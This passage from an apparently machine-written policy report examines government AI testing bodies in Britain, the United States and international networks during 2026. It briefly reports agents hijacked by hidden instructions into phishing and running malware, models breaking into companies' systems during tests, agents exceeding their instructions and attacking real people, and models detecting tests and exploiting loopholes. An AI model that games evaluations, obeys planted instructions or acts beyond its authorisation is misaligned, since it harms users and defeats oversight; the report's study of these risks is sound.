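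This argument has some merit. A model that can find unknown flaws in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed those flaws, and each additional organisation with access could leak it. But the institute's tests are most useful in the short period before a launch. If the American review took up most of that period, the British testers would get the model too late for their findings to change it.

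Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to widen access. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news internationally. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment. The usual figure of 17 days is the time between the two newspaper reports. Since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report, the institute probably went without some models for longer.

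*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the institute regained access after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. Being part of government helped the institute, because METR or Apollo Research could not have sent a minister to argue for them. But it was also why the White House saw the institute as a foreign body. The reported request did not concern METR, which is American.

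Butcher describes the American instruction to stop sharing models as an order, while Stan and The Straits Times describe it as a request. Anthropic complied. Companies that depend on the US government for contracts and permissions have good reason to treat its requests as orders, and the British government had no comparable leverage.

### Traces in British policy

The institute's findings are easiest to see in official advice on hacking. In early December 2026 the NCSC said that any analysis of cyber risks from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, published by fromIT, a security company that sells related services, links this statement to a test in which a model broke into a well-defended British test network on every run. The test resembles the institute's work, and if the institute ran it, the finding quickly changed the government's advice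 to organisations. The change was modest, since the NCSC repeated its existing advice and asked people to follow it faster.

On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that the institute thought developers most urgently needed. The institute argued that rapid progress had outpaced several ways of managing risk, and that dangers now appeared earlier, while companies were still developing a model. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the document as guidance on gaps in both training and evaluation. The institute hoped that the practices it developed with companies could later inform formal technical standards, but said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

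The institute presented this work as a way to deliver a commitment the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, had made at the United Nations on 22 September. Burnham had promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI securely and with appropriate transparency, and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to pursue them internationally. The institute's experience may well have shaped that promise, but the order of events shows only that the Prime Minister made it and the institute then took on part of the work.

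Narayan took a harder line in a speech on the same day as the call for best practice. Narayan had planned to say that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, and to announce amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The amendments would tighten the rules on when operators of critical infrastructure must report AI-related security breaches. *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (Collins, 2026) reported that Narayan also warned that British cyber defences would probably be breached and wanted more action on unauthorised activity by AI agents.

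The institute had documented unauthorised activity by agents in July, August and September, so its work was probably one reason for the minister's concern. There were other reasons too. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of their own, and the heads of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's main intelligence agencies, had reportedly warned ministers that hostile states and terrorists were using AI. The planned amendments also applied to companies that run infrastructure, and they would not have given the institute the right to test a model.

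The institute has influenced British policy more by drawing attention to problems than by supplying rules. Ministers now talk about agents exceeding their instructions, a problem that only specialists discussed until recently. No British law yet requires developers to act on the institute's findings.

### How far goodwill can carry it

Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and attracting strong technical staff to government despite paying less than the private sector. They also think its independence from the United States and China, the two AI superpowers, makes it well placed to act as an honest broker on technical questions.

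They argue that the institute's main activity depends on access to unreleased models, which it can no longer take for granted. They suggest that it put more effort into work that does not need this access. It could help British companies that check AI systems become trusted suppliers, set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and develop ways to verify what AI developers and agents are doing. Giving the institute a larger role in the domestic market would be a political decision, since it goes beyond the institute's present remit as a research body.

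This plan would make the institute harder to sideline, and Inspect and the open-weight study show that it can do valuable work without a developer's permission. But neither would have let the government learn, before release, what Mythos 5.1 could do. The institute relies on early access for its warnings about new models. If it gave up that access, it would learn about a dangerous capability at about the same time as everyone else.

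A legal right to test models would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. It would be more limited than a similar American law, because the leading developers train most of their models outside Britain. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, but a company that objected could launch there late or not at all. It could also keep its strongest models for internal use, which a condition on sales would not cover. A British law would not have settled the September dispute either, because developers would have had to choose between their British legal duty and a request from the US government.

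In October, Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' security was not good enough to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. Neither goodwill nor a right to test would remove this danger. Even if testers report that a model is dangerous and its developer decides not to sell it, the copy on the developer's computers could still be stolen.

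## The US government's testing centre

The US government's main testing unit is a centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The centre has had three names since 2023, and it lost two directors between April and July 2026. That summer it tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI, at the government's request, was limiting access to the model. The centre may therefore have had more influence over a release than any other outside evaluator, but its findings are secret. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had tested them.

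### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. The EA Crux Project's wiki article *US AI Safety Institute* puts its initial budget at $10 million, far less than its British counterpart now gets each year. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift since then from safety, such as building human values into models, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

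The first renaming reflected that shift. In June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would be the AI industry's main government contact for testing and look for weaknesses in both American and foreign systems.

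The centre also has duties that are unusual for an evaluator. According to NIST, these include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and helping to ensure that the United States dominates international standards. A foreign reader might reasonably doubt that a body with these duties can assess Chinese competitors fairly.

The second renaming was part of a government-wide change in terminology. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order on 29 September replacing the term "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order directed all departments and agencies to use "superintelligence" or "SI" instead, though some still say AI. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence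 (CAISSI).

The order almost certainly prompted the centre's renaming, though the exact day of the change is less clear. NIST's general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, was last changed the day after Trump signed the order, and a news report on 28 October described the centre as "recently renamed". Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the centre still tests ordinary commercial models. Its list of tasks opens with the same words as in June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI".

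The centre's leadership has been much less stable than its tasks. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, then replaced Burns within days with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. An official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in a different direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic (Khanna, 2026).

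Fall resigned in July after three months. MeriTalk reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and ANSI (2026) wrote in early September that Raman was still leading both organisations. The centre therefore had no permanent director while the government was working out how to test the most dangerous models.

### Voluntary agreements with developers

Developers let the centre test their unreleased models under voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover every leading developer.

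CAISI widened its coverage in May 2026 by signing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST lists only a few published reports on specific models, so CAISI must have kept most of its results private even before the White House restricted publication.

Private results can still be useful. OpenAI, for example, fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. But outsiders can't tell how often developers ignore findings. They have also lost some information about the testing agreements. Khanna cited public reports that CAISI had removed documentation about them, and asked the Commerce Secretary to explain why.

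The centre also works with companies that build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. The questions cover procedures that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. The models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use.

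The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them. DualChem, the partners' first benchmark, could help an official compare models, but it did not come out until 20 months after they announced their collaboration in February 2025.

### What CAISI found in DeepSeek's models

CAISI doesn't need an agreement with the developer to test Chinese models that anyone can download. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

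The differences in security were much larger. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether hidden instructions could divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In these simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malicious software.

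The results are a good reason for a company to be careful about giving a DeepSeek agent access to its email. The jailbreaking result is less useful for judging the risk from determined criminals, because they can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, and UK AISI has found more sophisticated attacks that also work on American models.

Members of Congress have cited these evaluations, though mainly to defend the centre. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, cited the DeepSeek work as evidence that published research helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He also credited CAISI with showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). In an August letter, Khanna cited the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking operations,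 and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent incidents involving future Chinese models. Neither letter names a company or agency that stopped using a model because of CAISI's findings.

### The June 2026 pause in public reports

Budd was writing because the White House had reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among the officials who gave the instruction.

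The reported reason was officials' growing concern that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. There was also a dispute about who should do the testing. Some officials thought the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI a week earlier.

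A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the President's AI agenda, but did not confirm or deny the instruction. CAISI was still expected to test models and share results within the government.

After the pause began, CAISI still published assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June; Kimi K3, in July; and GLM-5.3, in August. It has also issued draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, open for comment until February 2027, and on preparing for incidents during training and testing. But it seems to have become much more reluctant to publish about American models.

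Security is a plausible reason for this difference. Anyone can already download the Chinese models and test them for dangerous abilities, so a report gives attackers little they could not find out themselves. A report on an unreleased American model could show them what to try first. But the practice also means the public mostly sees the US government's findings about foreign competitors.

Even the reports on Chinese models reportedly became narrower. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeated Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. CAISI found in its September 2025 evaluation that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models did. According to Khanna, CAISI had stopped publishing such results by August 2026. Concern about hacking cannot easily explain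 the omission, because knowing that a model repeats propaganda does not help anyone break into a computer.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order behind the pause, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It sets up a system for testing the hacking ability of advanced models, outside the centre's existing agreements. The order gave the Treasury, the Department of War and Homeland Security 60 days to design the system. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency, CISA.

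The departments had to develop a classified set of tests and determine how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary process with the following steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
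3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access in order to improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, which may happen some time before the public launch, so a developer that followed every step might wait considerably longer than a month to sell the model widely. An earlier draft reportedly gave the government 90 days.

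The order gives the NSA's director the final decision on "such a determination", after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. It is not entirely clear what the phrase covers, because the sentence before it mentions setting the threshold, designating models and sharing assessments with developers and researchers. Budd took the phrase to mean that the director decides when sharing is appropriate. The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that advises on science policy, thinks the director sets the standard and decides which models meet it.

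This part of the order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the three departments must consult. CAISI's task list mentions leading "unclassified evaluations", so the centre could keep testing models for other risks while the security agencies ran the classified hacking tests. But the two kinds of test are hard to separate in practice because hacking is also one of CAISI's main subjects.

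Developers who take part may have to answer detailed questions about a model's design and training data. The Congressional Research Service warned that important developers could decline, that the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and that 30 days might not be long enough. It also noted that collecting sensitive information about models in government systems would make those systems a target. The order does not make testing compulsory, but Congress could, and some proposed bills would.

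### The August 2026 testing framework

The administration finalized its voluntary AI safety tests by its deadline, according to a White House official cited in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The report came on 3 August, days after Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three companies' systems during security tests. OpenAI had already disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The White House invited Anthropic to discuss the voluntary tests the next day, and reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too.

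The official did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that talks on the next steps were under way, so some companies may not have agreed to use the finished framework.

The most important parts of the framework still seem to be secret. In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* described the threshold as classified and reported that there were no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models the framework should cover or whether the government is applying it consistently.

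### GPT-5.6 and control over release

The government was influencing releases before it had finished the framework. In mid-June the Commerce Department banned foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline, according to Fortune (2026).

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office had then asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. A source said the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

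| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed Executive Order 14409 |
| Mid-June | The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 25 June | Axios reported the request to limit GPT-5.6 |
| 26 June | OpenAI opened a preview of GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed its controls |
| 7 July | OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 widely two days later |
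| 9 July | OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely |

OpenAI had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities over the preceding month. It knew it might have to stagger the launch, but according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had not expected to need government approval for each customer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes the arrangement more mildly, saying the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government. OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

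CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported, citing one source, that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

The official was right that Executive Order 14409 creates no licence, but the order does not ban licensing in general. It states only that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory system of approval, which leaves the government's other legal powers intact. The Commerce Department had just used one of those powers, export controls, to force Anthropic's models off the market.

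OpenAI could legally have refused the White House's request, but it had seen what happened to a competitor two weeks earlier. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had also spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the day before the request became public. Lutnick wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had, in Axios's words, "tested and approved" the model. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that nobody was giving approval.

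The restriction on GPT-5.6 is one of the best-documented cases of an outside body changing a release. Reporters learned that the White House had requested it, OpenAI confirmed the request, and the wide launch came 13 days after the preview began. But the White House made the request before CAISI had finished testing, so a CAISI finding probably did not cause the restriction, though an early result might have contributed. The tests may have helped to end the restriction, but without the results, outsiders can't tell whether CAISI convinced officials that the model was safe enough or whether the meetings mattered more.

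Anthropic's case is similar. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick described two weeks of work with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The government clearly controlled whether the models were available, but outsiders could not judge from its public explanation whether the risk had fallen.

Government influence then spread from individual launches to the choice of early customers. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a July CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the organisations in their early-access programmes for cybersecurity. The companies had previously chosen these organisations themselves. The White House again called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed.

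### The case for secrecy and the case for outside checks

There are good reasons to keep some of this work secret. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers could teach criminals to do the same, especially if software companies have not yet fixed the flaws the model exploited. Publishing the test questions would also let developers train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale AI's head of policy, argued in discussing DualChem that governments need tests that models have not been trained on. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that should help it design realistic tests but that it could not discuss in an unclassified report.

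These arguments are weaker for the rest of the system. The government could publish a general description of the threshold, the number of models it has tested, or its rules for choosing trusted partners, and none of these would reveal how to attack anything. Budd agreed that the security risks were serious and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible. Budd argued that open findings help other researchers, including those who build benchmarks for the private sector.

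The Federation of American Scientists is more worried about mistakes. In its view, if the same official sets a standard and judges models against it, no outside expert can catch errors, which makes the framework less credible. A threshold set too high would let a dangerous model through without further checks, while one set too low could slow the release of a model that would have helped defenders. Few people outside the agencies could discover either mistake.

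The order includes some checks, requiring three departments to develop the tests together and the NSA's director to consult other officials before making a determination. But all these officials work for the same President, and they could share an interest in approving a model that the administration wants to promote or in obstructing a company it dislikes. Obstruction is plausible because the government was in a legal dispute with Anthropic when the order appeared, although OpenAI faced restrictions too.

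The Federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and one run by MITRE, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff who know both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts limit outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They would check the evaluations, and government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would take more time and money but considers the increase manageable.

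This would be an improvement, because the assessors could see classified material that METR or a university normally could not. However, the Defense Department already has contracts with the centres the Federation names, and the NSA is part of that department. The assessors would be independent of the developers, but much less so of the officials whose judgement they were checking. Adding experts from NIST, or from a centre with a different sponsor, might help.

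The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This is the easier reform because it would reveal nothing about a model's abilities. Early access to a powerful model has security and commercial value, but a hospital or small bank cannot currently find out how to qualify. Public criteria would also make it harder for the government to reward friendly companies or exclude critics.

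## Cooperation between countries and international scientific panels

Governments have found it easier to agree on how to test AI than on who may test it. They have run joint tests, written shared guidance and backed two expert panels, but none of this gives one country a right to examine another country's models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British testing centre, even though the British and American centres belong to the same international network.

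### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding statement (2024) describes the members as technical organisations. India and China are not members.

In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) quotes the British institute as calling the change a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, with more emphasis on developing test methods. Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that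 year. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

Members met in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance document. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document is for outside evaluators and builds on earlier NIST guidance. It covers how to choose a benchmark, keep settings and scoring comparable, improve elicitation and record what happened in a test.

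The network's guidance is advisory, and the network cannot require a developer to supply a model or a member to act on a result. Each member has only the powers its own government has given it. For example, the European AI Office can enforce a law, but UK AISI cannot.

### The third joint test

The network's second joint test, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The third, published that July, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the United States as a participant, although the testers used American software for some of the hacking tasks.

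Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This half used 156 tasks in English, which the institutes translated into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others the request was innocent, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send out private data or money. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

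The organisers did not name the models. Model A was larger and closed, and model B was smaller and available to download. Human reviewers marked the results, and two other AI models marked them separately.

| Pass rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average across nine languages | 46% | 23% |
| Range across languages | 33% to 57% | 14% to 35% |
| English | 57% | 24% |
| French | 51% | 35% |
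| Farsi | 47% | 21% |

These rates are much lower than in the second exercise, which used conversations instead of agents, though the models and tasks also differed. They also measure more than safety, because an agent failed if it refused an innocent request and could fail because it couldn't use its tools. Agents made errors in carrying out about 30% of the innocent tasks in English.

The Farsi results show that a pass rate can be misleading. Model B's pass rate for protecting sensitive information was eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's analysts concluded that the model was worse at carrying out the malicious instructions hidden in its files when working in Farsi, not more careful. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as they got better at the language.

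### Disagreements over method

The institutes did not always agree on what counted as harm. Reviewers differed over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some reviewers marked every result as pass or fail, while others were more willing to mark a case as impossible to judge. The headline figures also vary a little within the report, since France's chapter gives model A's English pass rate as 60%.

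Translating the tasks was harder than expected because the agents' tools were code. The institutes had to decide which parts a programmer in each country would write in the local language. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool stopped working.

France objected that the AI judges were instructed to work out whether the user was malicious, which the organisers already knew, so it wrote and tried simpler instructions. One of the two judges disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient, but they were too strict in Mandarin.

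UK AISI led the other half of the exercise, on hacking. Britain, Australia and the European AI Office ran two downloadable models on 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and varied the settings. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than rewording the prompt or removing a single tool. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million barely helped. Making the output more random hurt one model's performance but not the other's, although the report's list of recommendations swaps the two models.

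Faults in the test environment were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of one model's failed attempts on the easier benchmark and 13% of the other model's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the models had to open, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues recommended checking that every task can be solved.

Although UK AISI led the work on that advice, it did not apply it consistently to its own tests. It added checks for solvable tasks only after the July 2026 incident in which its agents attacked real people.

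The joint test could not have affected a release, because the organisers kept the models anonymous and cared more about methods than scores. It did lead South Korea and Singapore to run their own test of whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer service work. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes that test. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes (2026) say they chose the subject because agents in the joint test had struggled with sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them.

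### Institutes in six other countries

The table compares six countries' institutes. It is unclear how much access any of them has to models before release, and none is known to test unreleased American models regularly, the way UK AISI does.

| Country | Legal form | Access to frontier models | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Institute within a government IT agency | Unclear beyond the joint tests | Co-led the second joint test and took part in the third |
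| Singapore | University research centre that the government designated as its institute | Unclear beyond the joint tests | Led half of the third joint test; agent test with South Korea |
| South Korea | Part of a government-funded research institute | Unclear beyond the joint tests | Joint tests; agent test with Singapore |
| Canada | Institute within the federal industry department | Unclear beyond the joint tests | Joint tests, including the Farsi analysis |
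| India | Government programme working through universities and other partners | Unclear | No part in the network's joint tests |
| China | Association of existing research bodies | Can test downloadable models; other access unclear | No part in the network's joint tests; member bodies publish their own work |

Japan's institute mainly issues guidance, including on what to evaluate and how to attack a model's safeguards. India's is closer to a research programme than a testing laboratory, while Canada's does both research and testing. In 2026 the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold dangerous test questions and details of jailbreaks.

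The absence of India and China causes practical problems. The network tested agents in Hindi, Telugu and Mandarin without either country's institute, so it had to find the language skills elsewhere. More importantly, a shared method that Chinese evaluators did not help write is unlikely to settle an argument about a Chinese model.

### How experts write the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, gives governments that cannot test frontier models themselves a summary of what others have found. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

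A team of over 30 people, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate advisers to a separate panel, which represents more than 30 countries and international organisations. The panel comments on a draft but does not write the text. Outside specialists, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups also review drafts. UK AISI and Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, jointly provide the secretariat.

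The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the panel's first report, under which the chair chose the writers and settled the final wording. Advisers who still disagreed could have their view recorded in a footnote or appendix. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Leaving the wording to the chair is faster and makes it harder for one country to block a finding, but it also means that a government's nominee on the panel does not commit the government to anything.

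The same rules required writers to use only high-quality sources, state their limitations and explain where experts disagree. Not all sources had to be peer-reviewed, because AI moves too quickly. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not cover the jump in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The report's writing group included people from the evaluators Epoch AI and Apollo Research, and its industry reviewers included the developers Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These contributors know the subject well, but they have an interest in what governments conclude about testing.

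The 2024 rules required neutrality on policy, and the 2026 edition makes no recommendations. This neutrality probably helps governments with opposite views on regulation accept the same summary of the evidence. It also limits the report's use to ministers, who can learn from it that current tests are unreliable but not whether to require better ones.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues described an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. Models had become more likely to detect that they were being tested and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so tests could miss dangerous abilities. Outsiders had done little to check whether developers were following their own frontier safety policies. Most of the policies were new, public information was scarce and no standard outside audit existed.

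The report also gives some evidence that testing affects developers' decisions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. But they did so under their own policies, so this doesn't show that outside evaluators caused the change.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created its own panel in August 2025. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, over 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026.

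| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Could nominate candidates; appointed the members through the General Assembly |
| Who writes | A team under the chair | The 40 members, with no more than two of any nationality |
| Who settles the content | The chair, under the 2024 rules | The panel, by broad consensus |
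| Subject | New risks from the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and effects of AI, except military uses |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The UN panel has a stronger claim to represent the whole world, since the General Assembly appointed it and its members come from every UN region. However, it covers a much broader subject, so it can give less attention to frontier testing. It also had only about four months between its first meeting and its first report.

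The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) still reached a similar conclusion about evaluation, calling testing methods underdeveloped and saying that the institutions needed for independent assessments "remain embryonic". Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models themselves. The panel had done no testing of its own, but it cited METR's research on time horizons and so brought an evaluator's measurement to UN member states.

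The two reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, two other panel members were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, and the panel cites that report.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel has not made clear how it secures and demonstrates its independence. Members must disclose their interests, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments wanted UN staff to provide only administrative and logistical help, while the UN's own description also allows "other substantive support" if the panel asks for it. That support could be harmless, but readers of the panel's reports would need to know what the staff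 contributed to judge whether it was.

### Use in national policy

It is hard to find a government that credits either panel with changing a law or a decision about a model. The clearest documented case of influence is still that UK AISI used the first report's interim edition when choosing what to test for. This affected a public body's priorities, but UK AISI also helps run the report, so it was not an outside reader.

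Other governments have publicised the findings. Australia's industry department, for example, published a summary and named the Australian adviser, Liming Zhu. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Britain's AI minister called the report an essential tool for policymakers. Neither the summary nor the foreword shows that officials did anything differently. The UN panel has a more formal route to governments because it presents its work at a yearly meeting on AI governance. That meeting was first held in Geneva in July 2026 and cannot make binding rules.

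The reports may have had more influence than these examples suggest, because some of it could leave no public record. For example, an official who reads that models can recognise when they are being tested may ask a developer better questions in a private meeting without citing the report.

### Shared methods between rivals

Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the United States and China agreed to hold new AI safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May. Talks are a more modest step than joint testing. Former American officials argued that such talks would show Washington how far China had advanced and where it was vulnerable. This argument is a good way to win support for the talks in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal very little.

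*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a September 2026 proposal for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Experts saw room for cooperation on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks, despite the rivalry and accusations of AI theft.

A summit in Washington followed within days. It ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). Instead, the two governments each issued a statement, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The statements are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses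 "AI".

On 12 November, the United States and China were still developing a direct alert channel for superintelligence incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. The two governments also planned to exchange best practices for testing advanced models.

Exchanging practices should be the easier of the two plans. Advice such as checking that a task can be solved helps both countries and reveals no secrets. Sharing elicitation techniques is more sensitive, because a technique that brings out a model's full hacking ability in a test could also help an attacker. Even Canada, writing for a network made up mostly of allies, wanted evaluators to withhold some of this material.

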